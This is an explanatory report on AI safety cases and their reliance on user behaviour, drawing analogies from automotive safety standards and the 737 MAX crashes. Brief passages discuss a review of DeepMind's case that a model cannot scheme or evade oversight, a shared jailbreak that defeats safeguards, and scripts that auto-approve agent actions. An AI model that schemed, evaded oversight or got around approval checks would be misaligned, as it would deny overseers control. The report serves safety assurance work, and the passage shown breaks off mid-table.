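# Can AI safety cases rest on assumptions about how users will behave?

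## What a safety case is and where it depends on users

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer usually writes it, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, reads it before deciding on the release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace, car making and healthcare have since adopted them. More recently, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their policies for highly capable models, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, began a research programme on them in 2024.

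In many industries, the older way to assure safety was to follow design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey the rules without working out how its own plant might fail. A safety case makes the developer do that work, since reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) found little empirical evidence either way on whether safety cases make systems safer, though most practitioners think they work. Critics reply that a poor safety case gives false comfort, and safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely rubber-stamps a decision.

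Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objective, argument, evidence and scope. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters for a doctor to read and sign. The objective might be that at most one in 2,000 letters sent to patients contains a dangerous error. The argument might be that the model makes such an error in at most one draft in 100 and doctors catch at least 95% of these errors, so at most one letter in 2,000 goes out with one. The evidence might be a trial in which specialists checked several thousand drafts for such errors. The scope would specify the model version, the hospital, the kinds of patient, and the condition that a doctor signs every letter.

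Safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models have the same parts. In an example sketched by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is for the system to have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event, and the evidence includes tests for dangerous capabilities. The scope covers release to anyone with a free online account.

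### Claims and assumptions

In the hospital example, the model's error rate is a claim supported by evidence, because specialists marked the drafts. But nobody measured the doctors' 95%. It is an assumption, meaning that the argument takes it as given, and we call it a user assumption because it concerns what users will do.

The two numbers look alike on paper, and the result depends equally on both. If tired doctors catch only half the errors, one letter in 200 goes out with an error, ten times the limit, even though every measurement of the model was correct. More testing of the model would not reveal the problem. The hospital has shown only that the letters are safe enough if doctors catch 95% of the errors, a condition that a busy reader can easily miss.

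Every safety case needs assumptions. AISI points out that anyone who writes one for advanced AI today must assume the results of experiments that nobody has yet run. Buhl and colleagues include assumptions in the safety case's scope, where a reviewer can find them and judge whether they are reasonable. Developers do not always list them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because it acknowledged in its safety framework that safety cases need many assumptions but did not spell them out.

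Even an explicit assumption can escape scrutiny. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had rated unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and this rating determined how strict the design requirements were. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, the rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding in time. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but simulated only the movement of the tail surface that MCAS controls. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

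The NTSB compared the two flights that crashed with an earlier one on which a different crew met the same fault and landed safely. The three crews responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumption. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, and Boeing did so for all its models. The investigations were still open when the NTSB wrote, and it noted that training and earlier experience also affect how pilots react. Its criticism of the method holds whatever the investigations found about those factors, because Boeing's evidence about pilots came from a cockpit with fewer alerts than they would face in a real emergency.

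Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar weak point. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One line of the argument assumed that, under ordinary oversight, all but the most skilled human employees are unable to do severe harm. A scheming model would therefore need to be as good at evading notice as the best humans, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini was not. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the support for the assumption about employees, which DeepMind had labelled "threat modelling and examples", was a short paragraph containing an analogy.

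They also found counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders. In both cases ordinary checks failed without anyone hiding anything. If ordinary oversight can miss that much, a model might do severe harm without exceptional stealth, so a low score on stealth tests is weak evidence of safety. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or meant it only as research, so it would be unfair to call this a failed release decision. But the premise with the least evidence was the one about what the people around the model would catch.

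### Four kinds of user assumption

The user assumptions in AI safety arguments fall into four kinds:

- Users check the output and catch errors. A company releases a coding assistant on the ground that programmers read every change before it goes live.
- Users keep to the intended use. A developer leaves medical diagnosis out of the scope of its safety case and counts on people not to ask for one.
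- Hostile users give up before they get past the safeguards. A developer relies on a filter against questions about weapons because breaking it would take weeks of work.
- Businesses that deploy a model follow its developer's instructions. A developer argues that its purchasing agent is safe provided that the buyer has an employee approve each large payment.

The hospital's 95% figure, like the coding assistant example, depends on people checking the AI's work, which gets harder as AI systems do more on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as impossible for people to approve every action of an agent, a system that carries out long chains of actions by itself. It recommends that people decide at set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible an action is. A safety case for such an agent has to assume both that the developer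 picked the right points and that the person asked was paying attention.

Assumptions about intended use are the easiest to write down because they need only one line in the scope. But users can still ask for a diagnosis even if the scope excludes it. Buhl and colleagues add in a footnote that a safety case may need to explain how the developer will prevent uses outside the scope. If it does, the assumption becomes a claim that needs evidence.

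With hostile users, there are two unknowns: how much work it takes to defeat a safeguard and how much work an attacker is willing to do. Hired testers can estimate the first, but they reveal much less about the second. Some attackers can also build on other people's work. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a response team dealing with a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that someone has posted on social media. The team can go back to the safety case to check whether the existing safeguards are still enough. An argument that assumed each attacker would need weeks of effort would be weakened, because anyone who reads the post can use the jailbreak without doing that work.

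Businesses come between the developer and the people who use the model. Under the Singapore guidance, the developer of an agent builds the oversight tools, and the business that deploys it chooses which to use. The developer's safety case can therefore depend on a company it does not control, and on that company's staff. The purchasing agent is safe only if the business sets up the approval step and the employee checks each purchase before approving it.

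### Why cars are the natural comparison

The 737 MAX assumptions failed even though pilots train for years. Most people who use a chatbot have had no training in supervising one. Car makers also sell to the general public, and the maker of a car that can steer itself has to predict what an ordinary driver will do while the car is steering.

Some manufacturers must also argue that their vehicles are safe before they can sell them. The European Union requires makers of fully automated vehicles to submit documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for such vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless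 vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must also monitor how their vehicles perform on the road. The rules do not cover driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so technical standards are a better guide for the cars that rely most on their drivers.

The standards use a scale from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which grades driving systems by how much they leave to the human.

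| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Taking over when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A user who stays ready |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, in all conditions | System | System |

Most of the difficulty with users arises at Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. A chatbot resembles a Level 2 car if the user has to check every answer, and an agent that works alone until it stops to ask for approval is closer to Level 3.

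Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different hazards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error that makes the brakes malfunction. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which concerns systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a highway, though no part has broken. ISO 21448 is the closer model for AI, since a language model that invents a drug dose is usually not broken either, and ISO specifically identifies machine learning as a technology to which such shortfalls are relevant. ISO 21448 also treats the user's understanding of the system and its limits as essential to safety.

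Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" for an argument they assemble at release, mostly from tests in which the finished model did nothing alarming. Safety engineers start a safety case during design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. The car standard ISO 21448 likewise covers design, testing and the period after sale, so a maker that doubts its drivers will pay attention can still change the car.

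The comparison is limited because a car has one job, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for such a model one by one. ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats, so it does not address hostile users.

### Two meanings of "misuse"

Car engineers and AI researchers use "misuse" to mean nearly opposite things. ISO defines it as use in a way the maker did not intend, often because the user is overconfident in the system, and expressly excludes use intended to cause harm. In AI papers, the word commonly means use that is intended to cause harm. For instance, DeepMind's safety framework has a category for misuse, while DeepMind researchers elsewhere list mistakes as a separate kind of risk.

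A patient who relies on a chatbot for a dose, though the developer never meant it to give medical advice, is misusing it in the car engineer's sense, while someone who coaxes weapon instructions out of it is misusing it in the AI researcher's sense. From here on, this report uses "misuse" in the ISO sense and "malicious use" for use with intent to cause harm. A warning label might deter the patient but will not stop the person who wants the weapon. An AI safety case that reports a low risk of "misuse" may cover only one of these two kinds of use. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover human misuse or harm from mistakes at all.

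## Deciding which misuse a maker must foresee

No maker can plan for everything that people might do with its product. Car standards therefore limit this planning to reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning misuse that a maker could predict from ordinary human behaviour. A safety case has to show what happens when users misuse the product in these predictable ways, but it can leave out other misuse. This gives a maker in a hurry to release a reason to classify few kinds of misuse as foreseeable.

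### Direct and indirect misuse

Misuse in the ISO sense includes drivers' accidental slips. It can also result from overconfidence, as when a driver who has watched the car steer well for months starts reading messages at the wheel.

Direct misuse can cause the system to behave dangerously. In ISO's example, a driver switches on a highway function in a town, and the car fails to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes dangerous behaviour harder to control or more harmful, but does not cause it. A driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 assistant can no longer correct its errors. A passenger who unbuckles a seat belt while the car drives itself will be hurt worse in a crash.

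These labels apply whether or not the car can handle the behaviour safely. The sleeping driver is misusing the assistant even if a camera detects it and sets off an alarm. A maker that adds such a camera must therefore keep the sleeping driver on its list and show that the camera works.

ISO excludes malicious use, security attacks, deliberate changes to the system and "feature abuse", its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, asked industry experts which driver behavior falls under these exclusions. The experts excluded drivers who deliberately ignore requests to take over and drivers who attach an object to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands.

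The line between misuse and abuse is not always clear. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research institute TNO, defines abuse as use by a driver who is incapable of driving when needed. Read literally, that includes a sleeping driver, whom ISO counts under misuse. According to the study, abuse is out of scope because nobody can put accurate statistics on it. But a maker that has seen some drivers fool the sensor can predict that others will, even if it cannot say how many. A safety case may therefore still need to address such behaviour, even though ISO 21448 does not cover it.

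### Three conditions for one accident

ISO illustrates indirect misuse with a Level 2 highway assistant and a camera that watches the driver. In this example, an accident requires three things at once:

1. The car steers wrongly, because something on the road, such as faded lane markings, exposes a weakness in its sensing.
2. The driver is inattentive and does not notice in time to correct the steering.
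3. The camera misses the inattention, because something exposes a weakness in it too, such as sunglasses that hide the driver's eyes.

If any of the three is missing, the accident does not happen. An attentive driver corrects the steering, and a working camera alerts an inattentive driver in time. If the car steers correctly, the driver's inattention does no harm on that occasion.

The three can share a cause, however. Becker and colleagues list glare among the conditions that can make a forward-facing camera fail, and they recommend that driver monitoring work even when the driver wears sunglasses. Low sun could therefore both impair the car's sensing and prompt the driver to put on sunglasses that block the monitoring camera's view of their eyes. A maker that treats the three as unrelated would underestimate how often they coincide.

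ISO calls a shortcoming in a system's specification or performance a "functional insufficiency", and the term includes an inability to prevent foreseeable misuse, or to detect it and limit its effects. The camera's failure to notice the driver is therefore a shortcoming of the car, just as the bad steering is. The maker cannot end its analysis by pointing out that the driver should have been watching. Leaving out the camera would not help, because an incomplete specification that contributes to the same inability is also an insufficiency.

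Suppose the hospital from the previous section applied this rule to its discharge letters. A doctor who signed a letter without reading it would be committing foreseeable indirect misuse. If the software accepted a signature two seconds after the doctor opened a two-page letter, that would be a shortcoming in the software, and its developer would have to reduce the risk or show that it is acceptable. The assumption that doctors catch 95% of dangerous errors would then also depend on the software's design.

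### How makers find foreseeable misuse

Engineers usually begin with structured brainstorming. Becker and colleagues analysed a generic Level 3 system for highways using the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448, which divides a driver's response into recognising the situation, judging what to do, and acting. At each step, analysts think of ways the driver might go wrong, using prompts such as "false recognition", "judgement errors" or "unable".

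At the recognition step, for instance, a driver might mistake another system's warning for one from the highway system and use the wrong controls. At the judgement step, a driver might try to switch the system on where it was not designed to work. At the action step, a driver who is asleep or ill might be unable to take over.

The study listed 22 possible triggers of this kind. Ten concerned the driver and twelve concerned the interface, including a case where a passenger switches the screen to a media page and the driver loses access to the controls. An analysis limited to driver behavior would have missed more than half of them. Becker and colleagues did no simulation or road testing, though, so the list does not show how often these triggers would occur.

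Analysts can also identify misuse by taking each mistaken belief that users hold and asking what someone who held it would do. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a British evidence review, found, for example, that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities and overestimated what the systems could do.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Validating Foreseeable Misuse in Safety of the Intended Functionality*, studied drivers who rely too much on automatic emergency braking. The system is designed not to intervene at high speeds, so a driver who expects it to brake may react too late. An initial calculation put the risk just within the acceptable limit. After detailed simulations and experiments with human drivers, Kang and colleagues concluded that significant risks could remain even though the system worked as intended. They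 also complain that ISO 21448 lacks concrete guidance on how to validate misuse scenarios, so two makers could follow the standard and test very different things.

Restrictions on use can also create false beliefs about when a system may be used. Becker and colleagues considered banning their system from reversible lanes, where the direction of traffic changes, unless a suitable barrier separated the car from oncoming vehicles. But drivers might not know which barriers are suitable, so the car would have to check the barrier itself. A developer that prohibits using its chatbot for medical advice has the same problem, since users may not know where general health information ends and medical advice begins.

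Field data can reveal misuse that nobody thought of. Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report some crashes of vehicles with Level 2 to Level 5 systems, according to Espeland's *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (2026). Crash reports omit drivers who made the same mistakes but didn't crash. They also arrive only after release, so the maker still needs a list of foreseeable misuses before the first sale.

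### A test on the road

The Dutch infrastructure ministry wanted to know whether the ISO 21448 approach could help judge how well a car and its driver work together. Van der Ploeg and colleagues tried it on mode confusion, in which the driver is mistaken about what the car is doing. They chose a BMW 740d, which offers everything from manual driving to Personal Pilot, a Level 3 mode that drives the car in motorway queues at up to 60 km/h. The manual lists more than 30 conditions for using Personal Pilot, including a dry road, mobile phone reception and a driver without gloves.

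The researchers used the manual to draw a diagram of how the car changes modes. They picked two of these changes and mapped each message between car and driver. For each message, they asked whether the recipient would notice it and interpret it correctly. Finally, they drove the car around Düsseldorf to see which of the possible problems occurred.

One switch was from hands-on to hands-off driving at Level 2. According to the manual, the car offers the hands-off mode automatically when conditions are right, and the researchers took this to mean the mode would also start automatically. On the road, the dashboard showed that the mode was ready, but it started only when the driver let go of the wheel. A driver who had studied the manual could have made the same mistake.

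The other switch was from Personal Pilot back to manual driving. On one drive, the traffic ahead sped up seconds after the mode had started, and the car prompted the driver to take over without advance warning. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor while touching the wheel only lightly. The car did not respond, because in this mode the accelerator works only when the driver is holding the wheel. United Nations rules contain the same condition, so the car confused its driver even though it complied with them. The researchers suggest that a spoken prompt to grip the wheel could have cleared up the confusion.

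These tests show that the method can find real problems, but not how common they are. Other test drivers took over without trouble when the traffic did not call for sudden acceleration. Van der Ploeg and colleagues left open the question of how to find every such combination of circumstances. They also looked only at switches between modes, so they could have missed confusion that arises while a mode is running.

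The analysis also assumed a driver who relied on the manual alone, though the researchers doubted that people read such a long document thoroughly. Drivers also bring expectations from other cars, and something that would confuse a newcomer may not confuse an experienced assessor. Even a late reaction may be due to distraction or a heavy workload rather than confusion. The study did not estimate how likely confusion was to lead to a crash, so it cannot show which problems would justify a redesign.

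### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar concept. *Article 3* defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but that a provider could predict from how people behave or how the system interacts with other systems, including other AI systems. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the instructions require a doctor to read every letter, a doctor who signs without reading departs from that purpose.

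Both definitions measure misuse against what the maker intended. The Act's definition does not divide misuse into direct and indirect, and it has no explicit exception for deliberate violations or intent to harm. A provider that wanted to exclude a deliberate but predictable workaround would therefore find less support in the Act's wording than in ISO's. The Act also mentions interaction with other AI systems, which matters for agents that deal with one another.

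For a general-purpose model, the harder question is what counts as the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this in explaining which systems fall under the Act's stricter rules. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing promoted the excluded use. The guidelines are a draft and not legally binding, but the same reasoning applies to safety cases. If a developer advertises an assistant for every question in life, it cannot convincingly call a medical question misuse.

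### Six behaviours of AI users

The table applies the car categories to six things that users of AI assistants and agents might do.

| Behaviour | Closest car category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor signs an AI-drafted letter without reading it | Indirect misuse: nobody catches the error | Good |
| A programmer gives a coding agent access to a live database, although the instructions call for a test copy | Indirect misuse: an error does more damage | Good |
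| An employee writes a script that approves every purchase an agent proposes | Feature abuse, outside ISO 21448 | Clear, but the exclusion is risky |
| A business connects its purchasing agent to a supplier's sales agent, a combination the developer excluded | Direct misuse | Partial |
| A patient asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a drug to take | Direct misuse, if the developer excluded medical advice | Poor |
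| A user disputes a correct answer until the chatbot changes it | None | Poor |

The first two behaviours have close parallels in cars. The doctor resembles the inattentive driver, and the programmer resembles the passenger without a seat belt, whose choice makes a crash worse but does not cause it. In both cases the product has a specific job and the developer has given a clear instruction, so it is easy to tell when the user has not followed it.

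Like the object on the steering wheel, the employee's script makes the system register a check that no human is performing. Under ISO 21448, the developer could exclude it from the safety analysis as feature abuse. Excluding it would be unwise for an agent that asks for approval dozens of times a day, because a bored employee with some programming skill could write the script in minutes. A safety case that depends on human approval should treat this workaround as foreseeable.

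Connecting one company's agent to another's is only sometimes misuse. If the developer excluded such connections, a business that makes one is misusing its agent, much as a driver misuses a driving function meant for highways by using it in town. But if the developer sells the agent to negotiate with suppliers, dealing with another company's agent is part of its normal work, and the developer would have to test for it as a car maker tests for other traffic.

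Whether the patient is misusing the product depends on a boundary that a general-purpose model may not have. A car maker can specify the roads on which a function may operate, and the car can check a map. A chatbot has no comparable map of topics, and a question about ibuprofen might come from a nursing student or from someone about to take the tablets. If the developer has not clearly excluded medical advice, a patient who asks for it is not misusing the product.

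The patient also both triggers the chatbot's error, by asking the question, and is the only person who could then catch it. ISO's camera example keeps these two roles separate. People often ask because they do not know the answer, which makes them less likely to notice a wrong one. The developer therefore cannot treat the error and the failure to notice it as independent events.

A user who keeps arguing with a chatbot is not misusing it, because disagreement is a normal part of conversation. If the model abandons a correct answer under pressure, it is performing poorly in ordinary use. Calling the user's persistence misuse would wrongly shift attention from the model to the user.

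The categories work better when a safety case covers one deployment with a specific job, such as the hospital's letter-drafting tool. For a general-purpose assistant, a list organised by topic would never end. Becker and colleagues had a similar problem with highways, where they could describe triggers generally or try to list specific ones from nearly infinite possibilities. One of their experts reported working at both levels. An AI developer could do the same, starting with behaviours that recur across topics, such as accepting an answer unchecked, leaving out an important fact or giving an agent too much access. It could then examine each behaviour where an error would do the most harm, such as when a patient asks about a dose without mentioning kidney disease.

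## How much credit a user may be given for catching failures

Besides listing foreseeable misuse, a car maker has to decide how far it can count on drivers to prevent harm when an electronic system fails, for example by steering back into lane. ISO 26262, the safety standard for faults in car electronics, lets makers take credit for this. The larger the share of drivers who could prevent the harm, the less strict the safety work on the system has to be.

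### From a judgement about drivers to a safety grade

Engineers start with a hazardous event, such as a steering assistant cutting out on a highway, and rate it in three ways. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. From E1 upwards, each class is about ten times as probable as the one below it (ISO 2018, the part of the standard that covers risk ratings).

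Controllability is the estimated chance that the driver, or someone else at risk, can act in time to avoid the harm. An annex to the standard, which is guidance and not a requirement, links its classes to percentages of drivers:

| Class | Description | Drivers who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
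| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% |

Together the ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, a grade from A to D that sets how strict the safety work must be. The standard contains a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add up the three class numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest grade; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower, or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

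Suppose a lane-centring system, which steers to keep the car in its lane, stops working at 110 km/h on a divided highway. The car could leave the road and hit something solid, so severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time on such roads, so exposure is E4. Only the judgement about drivers remains:

| Drivers who would steer back in time | Class | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |
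| 95% | C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| 99.5% | C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |

The car, the road and the possible crash are the same in every row, but a more favourable view of drivers can lower the grade and allow ten times as many dangerous random hardware failures. Schildbach puts the permissible rate at 10 per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for C or B.

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for NHTSA, rates five hazards of a generic system. With an engaged driver at Level 2, it rates four of them B and the fifth, excessive steering, D. With a disengaged driver, it rates all five D.

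The study treated engaged and disengaged drivers separately because of reports that people were misusing Level 2 systems despite warnings in the manual. It cites research in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and other research suggesting that attention takes about 10 seconds to return to the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 20 metres in 0.7 seconds and 300 metres in 10 seconds. Becker and colleagues reserved the lower grade for systems designed to keep the driver engaged, so telling drivers to pay attention would not have been enough to qualify.

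### The driver behind the percentages

ISO 26262 rates controllability for a driver who is fit to drive (not tired, for example), has a licence, and obeys the law, including the duty to take care around other road users. Schildbach summarises this as an average driver in suitable condition with standard training. A controllability percentage estimated for rested, law-abiding drivers may be far too high for people driving home after a night shift.

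Other rules in the standard limit this optimism. ISO requires makers to consider foreseeable misuse here too, and to choose the more severe class whenever there is reasonable doubt about a rating. Makers must also rate a system as if it had none of its own safety mechanisms, so they cannot lower the initial rating by citing a planned alarm.

The hospital's untested assumption that its doctors will catch 95% of errors resembles a C2 rating, although the car classes refer to shares of drivers, not errors. A reviewer who followed the car standard's rule for doubtful cases would choose C3, which gives the maker no reduction in its grade. The hospital could at least point to its doctors' medical training, but the developer of a public chatbot can't rely on its users having any equivalent of a driving licence.

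### A rating with little evidence behind it

*Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, traces controllability in cars to the European DRIVE projects of the early 1990s. The DRIVE team sorted vehicle faults by how well the person in danger could control the situation, from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable". Rating faults by their worst outcome would have made nearly all of them look equally serious, because engineers can imagine a fatal outcome for almost any fault. A later project, CAST, compared desk-based ratings with vehicle simulations and found that the two correlated for the simulated hazards.

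MISRA, a British car-industry body, adopted the idea in its 1994 guidelines for vehicle software. It told engineers to consider drivers' reaction times, experience, attentiveness and workload, how easily they would recognise the problem, and how smoothly the system would hand over control. In 2011, ISO 26262 made controllability one of its three ratings. Monkhouse acknowledges that the ratings often come from expert judgement, but considers this workable in an industry that changed its products slowly and kept the driver's controls much the same for a century.

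In *Agonising over ASILs*, Ellims and Monkhouse criticise the standard for giving engineers little help in showing that drivers would avoid harm. The standard requires a "defined rationale" for each rating and lists 14 actions drivers might take, 12 of which amount to keeping to the intended path or braking.

That gap matters because, as Ellims and Monkhouse point out, severity and exposure are largely fixed for a given situation. Controllability is the only rating that developers can do much to change. They can improve it honestly by making the fault milder, but a team that wants a lower grade can also make more optimistic assumptions about drivers, which are hard to challenge under the standard.

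Research suggests that people often respond poorly in emergencies. Drivers' braking reaction times range from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds, and some drivers brake too gently or even release the pedal. Ellims and Monkhouse also cite a book on survival psychology, which reports that only 10% to 20% of people stay calm in a disaster, while about 75% are stunned and think poorly. But accident records make drivers look worse than they are because they leave out those who reacted well, so the case against any rating better than C3 is weaker than it seems from these figures.

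### Where drivers' reflexes are enough

Ellims and Monkhouse worked for Protean Electric, a company developing electric motors that sit inside a car's wheels. If one motor fails, the wheels on one side may push harder than those on the other and turn the car off course. Drivers already correct without thinking for a similar pull when a gust of wind hits the car.

The team triggered motor faults in a moving test car to see whether drivers would respond in the same way, and estimated the driver's reaction time in 89 runs. Reactions generally came within half a second, the range expected of a reflex. In one run the driver began to correct the steering after about 0.2 seconds and had finished by about 0.5. Reaction times did not differ significantly between faults at the front and rear wheels.

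The engineers also limited how far a fault could turn the car, setting the limit at the point where the car would reach the edge of its lane. This agreed with an earlier study of how much unwanted turning drivers could tolerate. Monkhouse's thesis describes how a safety mechanism can monitor the difference in power between a pair of motors and reduce it or shut the motors down if it grows too large, so that the driver has to correct only the turning that the mechanism does not prevent.

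These results, reported by the developer's own engineers, come from one test vehicle, but they agree with independent studies of steering faults and crosswinds. They are good evidence for giving drivers credit when the fault is easy to feel and the right response is automatic. But Ellims and Monkhouse stress that after the first half second, when conscious thought takes over, nobody can be sure what a driver will do.

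Most review of AI output falls outside those conditions. An employee who approves a payment to the wrong supplier gets no immediate signal of the error, unlike a driver who feels the steering pull. To catch it, the employee has to read carefully, and perhaps check another document, when nothing seems wrong.

### How automation weakens the assumptions

The drivers in the motor tests were steering when the fault occurred. Monkhouse identifies three unstated assumptions engineers make about such drivers: the driver is always in control and responsible for the car, the driver always knows what is going on, and switching off a faulty system leaves the car safe.

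The idea that the driver is always in control comes from the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. This idea becomes less accurate as soon as the driver shares control with the car. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead but may not brake hard enough in an emergency. The driver has to understand this limit and step in. Drivers also differ in when they switch such systems on, so the maker cannot be sure whether the driver or the system will be controlling the speed when a fault occurs.

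A driver who steers and brakes has to watch the road, so engineers could assume that the driver was aware of the traffic. When the car does the steering and braking, the driver can lose track of the traffic without immediate consequences. Monkhouse gives the example of lane-keeping assistance, which corrects the steering when a car drifts. A driver who needs that correction has probably stopped paying attention, so the driver is least ready to catch a failure when the system is intervening most.

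Switching off a faulty system worked well when the driver was already driving. If an air suspension system fails, for instance, it can shut down and display a warning, and the driver can adjust. But when a system that is steering the car shuts down, someone who may be looking elsewhere has to take over. Ratings for other failures may also need revision, because engineers who rated a loss of power steering as controllable may have assumed the driver had both hands on the wheel.

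Monkhouse draws on "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial plants in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. People are worse at monitoring an automated task than at doing it themselves. Designers also tend to automate the easy parts first, leaving the operator with the hard ones.

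Bainbridge added that operators lose skills they seldom use, and that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A more reliable plant gives its operators less practice and less to hold their attention. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

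### Ratings that outlast the driver

A rating that gives credit for a human driver can also remain on file after the driver is removed. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn companies about this risk when they add self-driving equipment to an ordinary car. The car's makers may have accepted less strict safety work on some parts because a human could deal with a failure. The self-driving system must now deal with those failures, often without its designers having been told.

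Some of a driver's duties are easy to overlook, such as pressing harder on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails, keeping control after a tyre bursts, and getting to the roadside after debris smashes the windscreen. Koopman and colleagues advise designers to obtain or reconstruct the original assumptions about the driver, then show that the new system can do what the driver did. If the assumptions are unavailable, designers should analyse how the vehicle's parts could fail and assume that defects reported in similar cars will occur in theirs.

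Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for rating Levels 4 and 5 and chose C3 throughout, which gives no credit for human intervention. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the car's backup system instead of the driver. It distinguishes what the backup should achieve by design from what tests show it can achieve in a particular setting. For example, a car designed to pull over safely may not be able to if parked vehicles are blocking the hard shoulder. Under this proposal, which is not part of the standard, a rating would count only if it came with the conditions, the number of tests and a confidence limit.

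AI developers can make the mistake that Koopman and colleagues describe. Suppose the hospital has a program that flags possible drug interactions, and accepts its many false alarms because a doctor reads each one. The hospital then connects the program to an agent that writes and sends prescriptions. The program is unchanged, but its safety depended on the doctor's ability to tell real alarms from false ones. The hospital would have to show that the agent can do this too.

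### When the model improves and the reviewer relaxes

Even if the human stays, a better model can make the human's check worth less. The following illustration uses invented numbers. An agent takes 10,000 actions, and a reviewer looks at each before it goes ahead. The number of harmful actions that get through is:

actions × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

| | Harmful actions | Share caught | Harmful actions that get through |
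|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Better model, same vigilance | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Better model, less vigilance | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |

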